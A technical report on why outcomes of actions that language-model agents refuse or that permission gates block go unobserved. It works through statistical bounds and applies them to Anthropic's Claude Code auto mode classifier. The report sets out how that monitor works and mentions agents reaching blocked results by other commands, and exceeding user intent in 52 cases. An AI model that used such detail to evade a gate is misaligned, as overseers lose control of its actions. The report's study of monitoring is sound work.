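# Unobserved consequences of actions that language-model agents decline or are blocked from taking

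## What is not observed when an agent's action is stopped

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a user's goal by issuing commands that edit files, run programs and call web services. Some commands can do damage, so the model may decline to issue them, or a separate check, called the gate, may block them before they run. In either case, nobody learns what the command would have done. Developers therefore have outcomes only for actions that the agent and the gate both allowed as safe enough, and those outcomes alone are not enough to determine whether the risk estimates used to stop the others were right.

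Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches (lines of work kept on a shared server), wrote a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted the example from its log of past incidents, which includes a real deletion of this sort. It built auto mode, a classifier that checks commands before they run, to block such a command because the request is vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

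Suppose an agent is blocked from deleting several branches. The session's log may look the same whether the team had merged them all months ago and the user wanted them gone, or one of them held a colleague's unfinished work.

### Refusals, blocks and denials

A refusal, in which the agent itself declines, often comes before any specific command exists. If a user asks it to clean up the branches, the agent might answer only that it will not delete anything without a list. The transcript then contains that reply but no command. Anthropic's monitoring documentation describes an event for each permission decision, with the tool's name, the verdict (accept or reject) and the source of the verdict. A refusal without a tool call would presumably produce no such event. A worse difficulty is that "what would have happened" has no single answer, since the agent might have gone on to delete two local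 branches or forty remote ones.

An automatic block leaves a fuller record, because the agent has already proposed an exact command when a classifier or fixed rule stops it. An analyst can therefore identify the action whose outcome is missing. Claude Code, for example, has separate events for tool calls that need a permission decision, calls that auto mode denies, and calls that run successfully. But the record may contain no risk estimate to check for calibration, since some auto mode denials come without a classifier verdict, and a rule that forbids a command doesn't assign it a probability.

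A human denial also concerns an exact command. Anthropic's logs for Cowork, another of its agents, record whether the user approved each tool action, rejected it, or had already given permission for it to run automatically. A rejection without a comment does not show the user's reason. She may have feared damage, changed her mind, or known that a colleague was still using the branch. The colleague's use of the branch would be an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the record. Rejections are also scarce, since Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count.

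Actions that do run are not automatically labeled for harm either. The fields Anthropic lists for a tool result include an error message, the size of the result and the permission decision. A deletion that wipes out a week of somebody's work returns no error, so the log records it as a success. Running the action makes its outcome observable, but somebody still has to check whether it caused harm.

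### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning | In the branch case |
|---|---|---|
| x | Context: what is on record at the moment of decision | The user's request, earlier commands, the proposed deletion |
| r | Stated risk: the probability of harm that the agent or gate assigns before the action runs | 0.05, say |
| D | Execution indicator: 1 if the action runs, 0 if not | 0 after a block |
| Y(1) | Harm if run: 1 if running the action would cause harm, 0 if not | 1 if somebody still needed a deleted branch |
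| Y(0) | Outcome after a stop: 1 if harm follows anyway, 0 if not | 1 if the agent destroys the same work with another command |

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. Both belong to the same proposed action, but only one is ever observed, Y(1) when D = 1 and Y(0) when D = 0. The observed outcome is therefore Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0).

Research on loans and bail usually models only the outcome that follows a favorable decision. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) write the observed outcome as D times the true outcome, where D is 1 if the decision favors the applicant and 0 otherwise, so the observed outcome is zero after an unfavorable decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains a notation that reverses this numbering, with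 0 for granting a loan, and omits the outcome after a denial because it is treated as known. That is reasonable for loans, because a loan that nobody made cannot default.

However, an agent keeps working after a stop. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the model and turns to a human. Until then, the agent may ask the user, find a harmless alternative, or make the same deletion with a command that the gate allows. Y(0) includes the results of whatever the agent does after the block. The harm that a block prevents is Y(1) − Y(0), which is zero if the agent destroys the branches another way. The stop may also delay the work or leave it unfinished, in addition to any harm.

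### Calibration is a claim about groups

Stated risks are calibrated when they match the frequency of harm, so that P(Y(1) = 1 | r = p) = p for every value p that the gate or agent uses. If a calibrated gate assigns a 20% risk to each of a hundred commands, about twenty would cause harm if all hundred ran. Few actions receive exactly the same stated risk, so Rambachan and colleagues define calibration over a bin of predictions, such as those between 15% and 25%. The condition covers every action in the bin, including those that the gate stopped.

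The Brier score measures forecast error as the average of (r − Y(1))², so lower is better. A stated risk of 0.2 scores 0.64 if harm follows and 0.04 if none does. A forecaster can get a good Brier score without being able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to state its confidence of success. The agent succeeded on 5.7% of steps, and its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the training reward. Much of the drop in Brier score came from the agent learning the base rate of success.

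An agent can improve its score just by matching its predictions to the base rate. At a 5.7% success rate, an agent that always predicts 0.475 scores about 0.23 and one that always predicts 0.057 scores about 0.05 (lower is better), though neither distinguishes between steps. The trained agent also got better at distinguishing between them. Among the tenth of early steps in which it was most confident, success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

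A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong unless the probability was 0 or 1. Suppose the gate gives the branch deletion a 5% risk and lets it run, and a colleague loses a week of work. The loss is consistent with the estimate, since about one in twenty commands with that risk should cause harm. But if twenty out of a hundred independent commands rated at 5% caused harm, that would be strong evidence that the ratings were too low, because twenty is about seven standard deviations above the expected five.

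*CASEL* (2026), a method under which an agent runs an action directly only if its risk score falls below a threshold, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far the true average loss may exceed the measured one. For n labelled actions under a threshold fixed in advance, the excess is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, two hundred actions give a margin of almost nine percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 15,000 actions. *CASEL* counts only one record per session because actions within a session depend on one another, so a log with thousands of commands may provide far fewer records that count.

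*CASEL*'s guarantee covers the whole set of actions below the threshold but not a subset selected later, because harmful actions may be more common in that subset. For example, 1,000 deletions might each have a stated risk of 5%. If 18 of the 900 local deletions and 32 of the 100 remote deletions would cause harm, the stated risk is calibrated for deletions as a whole, since 50 in 1,000 is 5%. But 32% of the remote deletions would cause harm, which is more than six times the stated risk.

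If a rule then blocks every remote deletion, the log will contain 900 local deletions and 18 harms, a rate of 2%. An analyst who does not account for the blocked deletions will conclude that 5% was too high.

The execution probability, or propensity, is e(x) = P(D = 1 | x), the chance that a given proposed action runs. If a gate lets one remote deletion in fifty through at random, e(x) is 0.02 for remote deletions. Overlap is the condition that e(x) is above zero for every kind of action under study. The rule against remote deletions violates overlap because it makes e(x) zero for them, and e(x) would stay at zero over any number of further sessions under the same rule.

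### Selective labels, from bail to agents

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The defendants with known outcomes are those whom judges chose to release, so they are not a random sample of everyone who came before the court.

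De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained only on cases with observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), while its users want P(Y | X). For an agent, the first is the harm rate among commands that passed the gate, and the second is the rate among all proposed commands. They also doubt the overlap assumption, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labeled, because the clearest cases never receive a label. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant charged with murder may be ineligible for release. They propose accepting the experts' judgment as the true outcome wherever the experts consistently agree. That may be sensible for seasoned professionals, but doing the same for a gate whose risk estimates are in doubt would assume that those estimates are correct.

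In lending, mistaken rejections are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to automate small loans, using data from human loan officers. When the algorithm rejected someone the officers had approved, he could check its decision against the repayment record. When it approved someone they had rejected, there was no repayment record to check. A bad loan also costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, while the harm from a needless rejection falls mostly on the applicant and isn't recorded.

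If developers train an agent's gate on the outcomes of the actions it allows, its mistakes about blocked actions can go uncorrected. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, study a small predictor that decides which actions a larger model may execute. When the predictor scores an action too low, the action does not run, so no outcome arrives to correct the score. Their gate screens for usefulness rather than harm, but the same mechanism applies to a safety gate. If a safety gate underrates the danger of a command, the command runs and the outcome may correct the error. Overrating the danger blocks the command and prevents that correction, so overcautious errors should last longer. Wang and colleagues note that adding randomness does not solve this if it only varies the choice among actions that already clear the threshold,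 because actions below the threshold still have zero probability of running.

Engineers who work with simulated scenarios can assign risk labels even to actions that were never executed. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes outcomes as "selective and censored" because they exist only for executed actions, so it uses scenario ground truth to label every candidate action. A live coding session has no such ground truth.

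### Three questions about a stop

People who say a gate is too cautious can mean several things, each of which requires different evidence. They may mean that the stated risks are too high. Checking this calibration claim requires r and Y(1) for a group of actions that includes the stopped ones. It does not require data on the losses caused by the stops or on what the agent did afterwards.

It may instead mean that the stops cause more loss than they prevent. Let Y(1) and Y(0) equal 1 if harm occurs when the action is allowed and when it is stopped, respectively. Let H be the loss if harm occurs and c the loss from a stop itself. On average, a stop is worthwhile when [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)]·H > c. Suppose a lost branch wastes forty hours of work, a stop wastes fifteen minutes, and no harm follows a stop. Blocking is then worthwhile at any true risk above about 0.6%. At a true risk of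 2%, blocking is worthwhile even though 98 of every 100 such commands would have been harmless, and even if the gate's risk estimate was badly miscalibrated at 60%. If the agent goes on to cause the same harm by another route half the time, the break-even risk doubles to 1.25%.

A critic may instead object that another threshold would do better. Rambachan and colleagues compare decision rules by their expected payoff, assigning a value to each combination of decision and outcome. Two thresholds differ only in the actions that fall between them. If a gate now blocks everything at or above 10%, raising the threshold to 20% would release actions whose Y(1) nobody has seen. Lowering it to 5% would stop actions whose Y(1) is observable. This would be the easy case for a lender, but it is harder for an agent because those actions ran, so nobody knows what the agent would have tried if the gate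 had stopped them.

A gate can have a good threshold even if its risk estimates are poorly calibrated. If its estimates are all twice the true risk, doubling the threshold makes it stop the same actions as a calibrated gate with the original threshold, as long as no true risk exceeds 50%.

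## What execution logs can and cannot show in theory

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month. Its gate rates 9,000 of them at a 2% risk of harm, 800 at 10% and 200 at 40%. The gate blocks every action rated above 20%, so the 200 rated at 40% never run. Of the actions that run, 180 rated at 2% and 80 rated at 10% cause harm. Suppose also that someone has checked every outcome, so the harm labels are correct.

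### A threshold leaves no outcomes above it

The gate's risk estimates exactly match the harm rates among executed actions, since 180 of the 9,000 actions rated at 2% caused harm, as did 80 of the 800 rated at 10%. They would match just as well whether the 200 stopped actions, which the gate rated at 40%, would have caused 10 harms or 120. Ten harms would mean a true risk of 5%, far below the gate's estimate, while 120 would mean 60%, well above it. No statistic computed from the executed actions can distinguish these cases, because the executed actions are the same in both. If stopping an action is justified only when its true risk is above 10%, the gate should have let the 200 actions run in the first case and was right to stop them in the second.

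Overlap fails here because actions rated 40% have zero probability of being executed, and more data under the same threshold would not change that. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) separates uncertainty due to hidden outcomes from ordinary sampling error in simulated populations. As his samples grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, the average width of his guaranteed range for a forecaster's worst errors fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095. His simulation also posed an easier problem than the gate's log, since every kind of case had some chance of being observed.

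If the gate's 2% and 10% ratings were accurate, its 40% ratings may be too, but the executed actions provide no test of this because the gate stopped the actions it rated 40%. The stopped actions may also be of a different kind. For example, if the low ratings mostly went to file edits and the high ones to remote deletions, accuracy on edits is weak evidence of accuracy on deletions.

Lending data show how much can depend on such an extrapolation. Mansouri took 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known repayment outcomes. Another 180,903 had recorded credit scores below the lender's minimum of 660, and none of them received a loan. To include these applicants, he extrapolated from a regression fitted to the issued loans. He then compared the average error of three default-prediction models on the worst 5% of cases. A model that gave extra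 weight to defaults had the lowest error among accepted applicants, at 0.661, but the highest among all applicants, at 0.813 against 0.805 and 0.733 for the others. The second ranking depends on the extrapolation, which cannot be checked against repayment records for the 180,903 applicants below the minimum score.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can still say something without any assumption about the stopped actions. The 9,800 executed actions caused 260 harms. If none of the 200 stopped actions would have caused harm, the overall harm rate is 260 in 10,000, or 2.6%. If all of them would have, it is 460 in 10,000, or 4.6%. Econometricians call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. In the report's notation they are

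P(Y(1) = 1, D = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0).

The width of the range always equals the share of actions that the gate stops, which is two percentage points here.

The same procedure bounds the Brier score. The actions rated 2% contribute 9,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 176.4 to the sum of squared errors, and those rated 10% contribute 800 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 72. Each stopped action adds 0.4² = 0.16 if it is harmless and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is harmful, so the 200 stopped actions add between 32 and 72. Dividing the totals by 10,000 gives a Brier score between 0.0280 and 0.0320.

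Both ranges are narrow only because the gate stops so few actions. For the actions rated 40%, the true harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The Brier score, where lower is better, can also improve when the rating is less accurate. It is lowest if none of the stopped actions would have caused harm, although the 40% rating would then be badly wrong. If the rating is exactly right, the score is 0.0296. If the gate had rated every stopped action at 50%, the overall score would have no uncertainty, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, but nobody would have learned anything about those actions.

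### A monitor that has more information than the log

An execution log can be misleading even when overlap holds. Suppose an agent states a 20% risk of harm for each of 1,000 branch deletions, and 200 of them would cause harm if run, so the agent is calibrated. A separate monitor can see whether a branch holds unmerged work, which the log doesn't record. It stops 500 of the deletions, including 150 of the harmful ones. The other 500 run and cause 50 harms, a rate of 10%. An analyst who compares that rate with the stated 20% will conclude that the agent overstates the risk by a factor of two.

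The unmerged work is an unobserved confounder. Rambachan and colleagues measure its effect with a confounding function, the difference in harm rates between stopped and executed cases that look the same on the record:

δ(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1, x).

The true harm rate is the harm rate among executed actions plus δ(x) times the share of actions stopped. In the example, 30% of the stopped deletions and 10% of the executed ones are harmful, so δ(x) is 20 percentage points. Half the deletions are stopped, so the true rate is 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. The analyst can compute the 10% and the 0.5 from the log, but not δ(x).

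The more accurately a monitor blocks harmful actions, the more overcautious the agent appears in the execution logs. Suppose an agent estimates a 20% risk of harm for each of 1,000 deletions, and 200 of them would in fact cause harm. If a monitor blocked 500 at random, about 20% of the remaining deletions would cause harm, and the agent would look calibrated. If the monitor instead blocked all 200 harmful deletions, none of the rest would cause harm, and the agent's correct warnings would look baseless.

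Correcting the agent with this evidence makes its risk estimates less accurate. If the developer lowers the stated risk to 10%, the Brier score on the executed deletions improves from 0.10 to 0.09, but the score over all 1,000 deletions worsens from 0.16 to 0.17. The agent then understates the danger by half, while the developer's log shows an improvement. The error would cause harm if somebody later removed the monitor because the agent's ratings seemed reliable enough without it.

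Logging all of the monitor's inputs removes the confounding, but it may also reveal a lack of overlap, meaning that some kinds of action were never allowed to run. Suppose the monitor blocks every deletion of an unmerged branch and allows all other deletions. Once the log records which branches had unmerged work, the analyst can correctly estimate the risk of deleting a merged branch at 10%. The analyst can't use the log to estimate the risk of deleting an unmerged branch, because no such deletion has ever run. The extra logging is still useful because it lets the analyst see which outcomes are missing.

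### Limiting how far stopped actions may differ

With no assumptions, the harm rate among the 1,000 deletions lies between 5% and 55%. Rambachan and colleagues narrow such ranges by placing limits on δ(x). Setting δ(x) to zero assumes no unobserved confounding and gives a single number. Allowing any possible value gives the Manski bounds. Between these extremes, an analyst might assume that stopped actions are at most two or three times as risky as executed ones with the same record. Mansouri instead assumes that the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) differ between hidden and observed cases by at most a factor of Γ in either direction.

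Applied to the example, in which the true rates are 30% for the stopped deletions and 20% overall, these assumptions give the following ranges.

| Assumption about the 500 stopped deletions | Their harm rate | Harm rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 5% to 55% |
| At least as risky as the executed ones | 10% to 100% | 10% to 55% |
| One to three times as risky | 10% to 30% | 10% to 20% |
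| One to two times as risky | 10% to 20% | 10% to 15% |
| Odds of harm within a factor of 4 | 2.7% to 30.8% | 6.4% to 20.4% |
| Odds of harm within a factor of 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 7.6% to 14.1% |
| Equally risky (no unobserved confounding) | 10% | 10% |

The three narrowest ranges all exclude the true rate of 20%. An analyst with only the log would have no reason to reject them, because the factor has to come from outside the log. The mildest assumption in the table, that the monitor does no worse than chance, may be the most useful in practice. Its range includes the agent's 20%, so the analyst can't conclude that the agent must be overcautious.

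Assuming too small a limit on unobserved confounding produces confident mistakes. Mansouri tested this on loans whose repayment he knew, by hiding about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on the outcomes themselves. He repeated the test 20 times, with the true confounding factor set at 3. When he assumed no unobserved confounding, his method picked a better model in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16 of them. With the correct factor, at the level that considers the worst 5% of errors, it picked the better model in 37 of 60 comparisons and reached no conclusion in the other 23. Nobody knows the correct factor for a monitor that watches a coding agent.

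Rambachan and colleagues offer a way to use the method without choosing one number. They find the level of confounding at which a conclusion no longer holds, then ask whether confounding that strong is plausible. In their data on personal loans from a large Australian bank, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much confounding would eliminate that gap. In the deletion example, the conclusion that the monitor is overcautious no longer holds once stopped deletions are three times as risky as executed ones. That ratio is plausible because the monitor is meant to stop the riskier deletions.

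None of these limits can be applied to the first example. Each is stated relative to the harm rate of executed actions with the same record, and no action rated 40% was ever executed, so there is no rate to multiply by two or three. Because the limits need such a rate, Rambachan and colleagues assume strict overlap, which means that every kind of case has at least some minimum probability of execution.

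### Using several monitors

A developer who runs several monitors can sometimes do better without guessing at a limit. Economists call a variable an instrument if it changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of randomly assigning judges to defendants. For an agent, the developer could send each proposed action to a randomly chosen monitor.

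Suppose a lenient monitor receives 1,000 comparable deletions and stops only 100 of them, and the 900 that run cause 140 harms. The harm rate then lies between 14% and 24%, depending on how many of the 100 stopped deletions would have caused harm. The strict monitor's deletions gave a range of 5% to 55%. Because deletions were assigned to the monitors at random, both ranges apply to the same underlying rate, so the analyst can keep the higher floor and the lower ceiling, which gives 14% to 24%. This range contains the true 20% and excludes the misleading 10%. However, the lenient monitor lets through more deletions that cause harm, and the consequences of any action that both monitors always stop remain unobserved.

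### Knowledge from outside the log

Doctors similarly don't learn whether the patients they leave untested have a disease. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) models a patient's risk as a combination of recorded features and an unrecorded one, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with that risk but can also depend on other factors, such as unequal access to care. Many versions of the model would fit the same data, so it includes two kinds of medical knowledge. The first is the prevalence of the disease in the whole population. The second, called the expertise constraint, is that at least one feature, such as height, affects the chance of a test only through the risk of disease.

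Balachandar and colleagues prove, for a special case with normally distributed errors, that fixing one parameter does not on average increase the uncertainty about the others. In 200 synthetic datasets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate, though the expertise constraint did not improve accuracy for the parameter that governs the unrecorded feature. Each dataset was drawn from the same model that was then fitted to it, so these tests don't show what happens when the model is wrong. They also applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% of the women had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. With overall prevalence set at 2%, those rounded figures imply a rate of about 1% among the untested.

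If the overall prevalence of harm were known from an outside source, it could be used to estimate the risk of the actions a gate stopped. In the example of 10,000 actions, a prevalence of 3.4% would mean 340 harms. The log shows 260 of them, so the other 80 would come from the 200 stopped actions, which would confirm the 40% rating. But the calculation magnifies any error in the outside figure fiftyfold, because the stopped actions are a fiftieth of the total. If the 3.4% is uncertain by plus or minus half a percentage point, the risk of the stopped actions could be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

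The source of the figure is also unclear. Cancer develops whether or not anybody tests for it, so health services can count cases that a given hospital missed. But a blocked deletion destroys nothing, so no registry can count the damage it would have done. A developer might use the harm rate from before the gate existed, if the agent and its tasks have not changed much since. The expertise constraint is also hard to defend, because a classifier that reads text may respond to the wording of a command even when the wording does not change what the command does.

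Another kind of outside knowledge is an observable outcome that tends to agree with the missing one. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of default on a different loan. For a stopped action, the substitute could be the opinion of a judge who reads the command. Suppose the judge's labels match the true outcome for 90% of executed deletions, and the judge calls 30% of the stopped ones harmful. If the judge is equally accurate on both groups, between 20% and 40% of the stopped deletions are harmful. This range depends mostly on the assumption of equal accuracy, which is doubtful if the judge cannot see the unmerged work that made the monitor stop the deletions.

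### Treating consistent decisions as outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' consistent judgments as outcomes. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that a case will produce an outcome, they add the case to the training data with the experts' decision as its label. They can then reweight the remaining cases by standard methods.

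They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the method barely changed overall accuracy because workers rarely dismissed a call predictably enough for the 5% rule to apply. The researchers then altered the labels so that workers dismissed many more calls predictably and were always right to do so. A model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on the dismissed calls, and a test restricted to observed outcomes did not reveal the problem. This supports the method when the experts are right, but here they were right because the researchers had set the labels that way. The researchers left cases where experts share a misconception for future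 work.

The method is poorly suited to a permission gate. It assumes that each decision reflects a prediction of the outcome, but the gate stops actions at a 40% estimated chance of harm, when harm is still less likely than not. The method would label all 200 stopped actions as harmful, although 120 were harmless by the gate's own estimate. Consistency is also weak evidence when the decisions come from a fixed classifier, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. Agreement among several human reviewers working independently would be better evidence, though they could share a mistaken fear of an unfamiliar command.

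De-Arteaga and colleagues also use the comparison as a check, which may be the better use here. If a model trained on executed actions predicts that a command is safe and reviewers always reject it, the model, the reviewers or both are wrong. The developer then knows which stopped actions to investigate.

### Comparisons that survive the missing outcomes

An execution log can sometimes show which of two sets of ratings scores better, even though neither set can be fully evaluated. Suppose a rival gate gives the 800 actions rated 10% a rating of 5% instead, and otherwise agrees with the first gate. The rival's Brier score lies between 0.0282 and 0.0322, and the original's lies between 0.0280 and 0.0320. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the original is better by exactly 0.0002 whatever the stopped actions would have done, because those actions add the same amount to both scores.

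If the rival rates the 200 stopped actions differently, the answer depends on their missing outcomes. A rival that rates them at 10% instead of 40% has the better Brier score if their true risk is below 25%, halfway between the two ratings, and the worse score if it is above. To choose between the two, the developer only needs to know whether the true risk is above or below 25%.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, make a far more general comparison. They study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people, and judge each algorithm by its accuracy for each group and its fairness between them. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm can improve one of these without worsening another. When outcomes are missing, both an algorithm's accuracy and the position of the frontier are uncertain.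 Both depend on the same missing outcomes, so the researchers vary the accuracy and the frontier together.

When accuracy is measured by the rate of wrong decisions, and fairness by how equally two groups receive each decision, the fairness measure does not depend on outcomes. One can then test, without assuming why outcomes are missing, whether any possible set of missing outcomes could place an existing algorithm on the accuracy-fairness frontier. If none could, one can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Assuming no unobserved confounding and strict overlap, one can locate the frontier itself for any measure of loss.

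The paper is a preliminary draft, and its empirical applications are still under development. It concerns fairness between groups of people and does not mention agents. But a developer could ask the same kind of question about a gate, namely whether another rule would do better under every possible outcome of the stopped actions. Finding one would justify a change even if nobody ever learned whether the old risk estimates were right.

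### Rare, severe harms

The log is least informative about the actions developers care most about, those that could cause a disaster, because the worst-case bounds widen as the possible loss grows. In the example of 10,000 actions, the gate stopped 2%. If a stopped action could waste at most forty hours of work, the stops prevented an average loss of between zero and 48 minutes per proposed action. If a stopped action could destroy a database that took 10,000 hours to build, the range is zero to 200 hours. The log is the same in both cases and contains no information about the largest loss a stopped action could cause.

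Limits on how much stopped actions differ from executed ones can also fail when no executed action of some kind has caused a disaster, because the observed rate is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Mansouri notes that limits on odds have the same problem, since a zero rate among observed cases implies a zero rate among hidden ones at every finite Γ. He advises scrutiny when such certainty comes from a fitted model. An analyst who has seen 1,000 independent actions without a disaster would do better to start from the 95% upper confidence limit, which is about 0.3%. If the odds of disaster can be ten times higher for stopped actions, their risk could be as much as 2.9% rather than zero.

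Mansouri studies a related difficulty with a measure called conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. In his example, only a quarter of outcomes are visible, and half of those are harmful. One forecaster always predicts harm and another never does, so each is wrong in half the visible cases. If every hidden case is harmless, the forecaster who never predicts harm has an average loss of 0.25 over the worst half of cases, and the other has a loss of 1. If every hidden case is harmful, these figures swap. It is impossible to tell from the records which forecaster is better. The example has overlap, since every case had a 25% chance of being visible.

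His losses are prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so they don't distinguish a lost branch from a lost database. His result about sample size still applies to anyone trying to learn from rare cases. Even with no unobserved confounding, the error depends on the number of observed outcomes from the worst fraction. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, half of them run at random, and the worst 1% are of interest, that number is about 50. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many. A gate makes this harder because it stops the actions that look worst. If only one in fifty of the worst 1% runs, the expected number falls from 50 to 2.

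When someone can recover hidden outcomes, choosing them carefully makes them more informative. In tests on loans with known repayment, Mansouri uncovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Choosing them at random removed 16% of the remaining uncertainty about the worst errors, while choosing the cases whose outcomes would change the measured loss most removed a median of 61%. However, those outcomes existed before he looked, and Mansouri points out that the result of a loan nobody made cannot be recovered this way. Neither can the outcome of a command that never ran, so a developer would have to produce it by some kind of experiment. His ranking might still help to decide which stopped commands to test.

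### Gates that learn from what they allow

So far the gate has been fixed. If the developer retrains it on the outcomes of the actions it allows, a false alarm can go uncorrected, because the blocked action never produces an outcome. Wang and colleagues, who apply the selective-labels problem to a gate inside an AI system, write the data it learns from as

p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) · e(i),

where p_cand(i) is how often action i comes up and e(i) is its execution probability. Actions that the gate never allows have e(i) = 0, so they vanish from the training data however often the agent proposes them.

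Such false alarms can build up under even a simple gate. Suppose the gate allows each new kind of command at first, counts harms, and permanently blocks a kind once its observed harm rate reaches 20%. Suppose also that many kinds have a true risk of 5%, which the developer would accept. A single harm in the first five runs is enough to get a kind blocked, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Nearly a quarter of these acceptable kinds will therefore be blocked through bad luck, and no later run can clear them. In contrast, a kind with a true risk of 40% that was lucky at first would keep running, so its risk would soon become apparent.

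As a gate blocks more kinds of command, the commands that still run cause less harm, so the gate's record appears to improve. The execution log would not show the loss, which is the work that the agent no longer does.

Wang and colleagues present an argument and report no experiment. They treat safety only as one of several possible downsides, and they do not measure how often wrong scores persist. The loop may also be weaker in practice than in the simple example. A learned gate generalizes, so evidence that local deletions are harmless could lower its score for remote deletions. That would correct a false alarm if the two are similar, but create a dangerous error if they are not. A gate that nobody retrains on outcomes has no such loop, although it keeps its initial errors.

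They consider the problem tractable if the developer gives every stopped action a small, known chance of running, for example through an audit sample. The developer could then use those chances to weight the outcomes and estimate the gate's errors on all proposed actions. They leave open how large the chance must be when the gate and the agent's proposals both keep changing. If the gate screens for harm, raising that chance also lets more dangerous actions run.

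## What published figures on permission checks measure

Anthropic has published the design of auto mode, its permission check for Claude Code, and several sets of figures on how well it works. None of the figures comes from running an action that auto mode had stopped. Each therefore relies on a substitute for what the action would have done, and that substitute determines what the figure measures.

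### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the design of Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. When the agent proposes a tool call, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow or forbid particular commands. Auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no further check. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that reviews them.

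The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the call, the classifier rereads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow a call, and the tool output because a file or web page might contain planted instructions.

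If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the denial. After three denials in a row or twenty in total, the system falls back to a human. In March, a session with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the agent in such a session keeps working without the blocked action.

The classifier outputs only yes or no, so there is no risk estimate to check for calibration. A developer might use the probability the fast filter assigns to "yes" as a risk estimate, but Anthropic's figures don't include that probability.

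The classifier also judges whether the user authorized an action, not whether the action would do harm. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, can destroy a colleague's work or do no damage, whether or not the user authorized it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked for a force-push. A more accurate estimate of the risk would not correct such mistakes.

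### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and reported that it blocked 0.4% of benign calls (the false positive rate). The fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of benign calls. If nearly all the calls were benign, the filter flagged about 850 and the second stage cleared about 810 of them.

Anthropic does not explain how it determined which calls were benign. If it counted all 10,000 as benign, the 0.4% is the block rate, and any dangerous call among the forty blocked counts as an error. If someone read the calls and labeled them, the figure depends on that person's judgment. Anthropic also does not give the number of calls that reached the classifier. If only 2,000 did, the forty blocks would be 2% of the calls it classified.

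If the employees made those forty calls without auto mode, many of them will have run. Somebody could then have checked what the calls did, but Anthropic reports no such check.

Auto mode's false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it let through, was 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If it let through nine of the 52, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The fast filter's rate on the same set was 6.6%, or 3.4 actions, which is not a whole number, so Anthropic presumably averaged over several runs.

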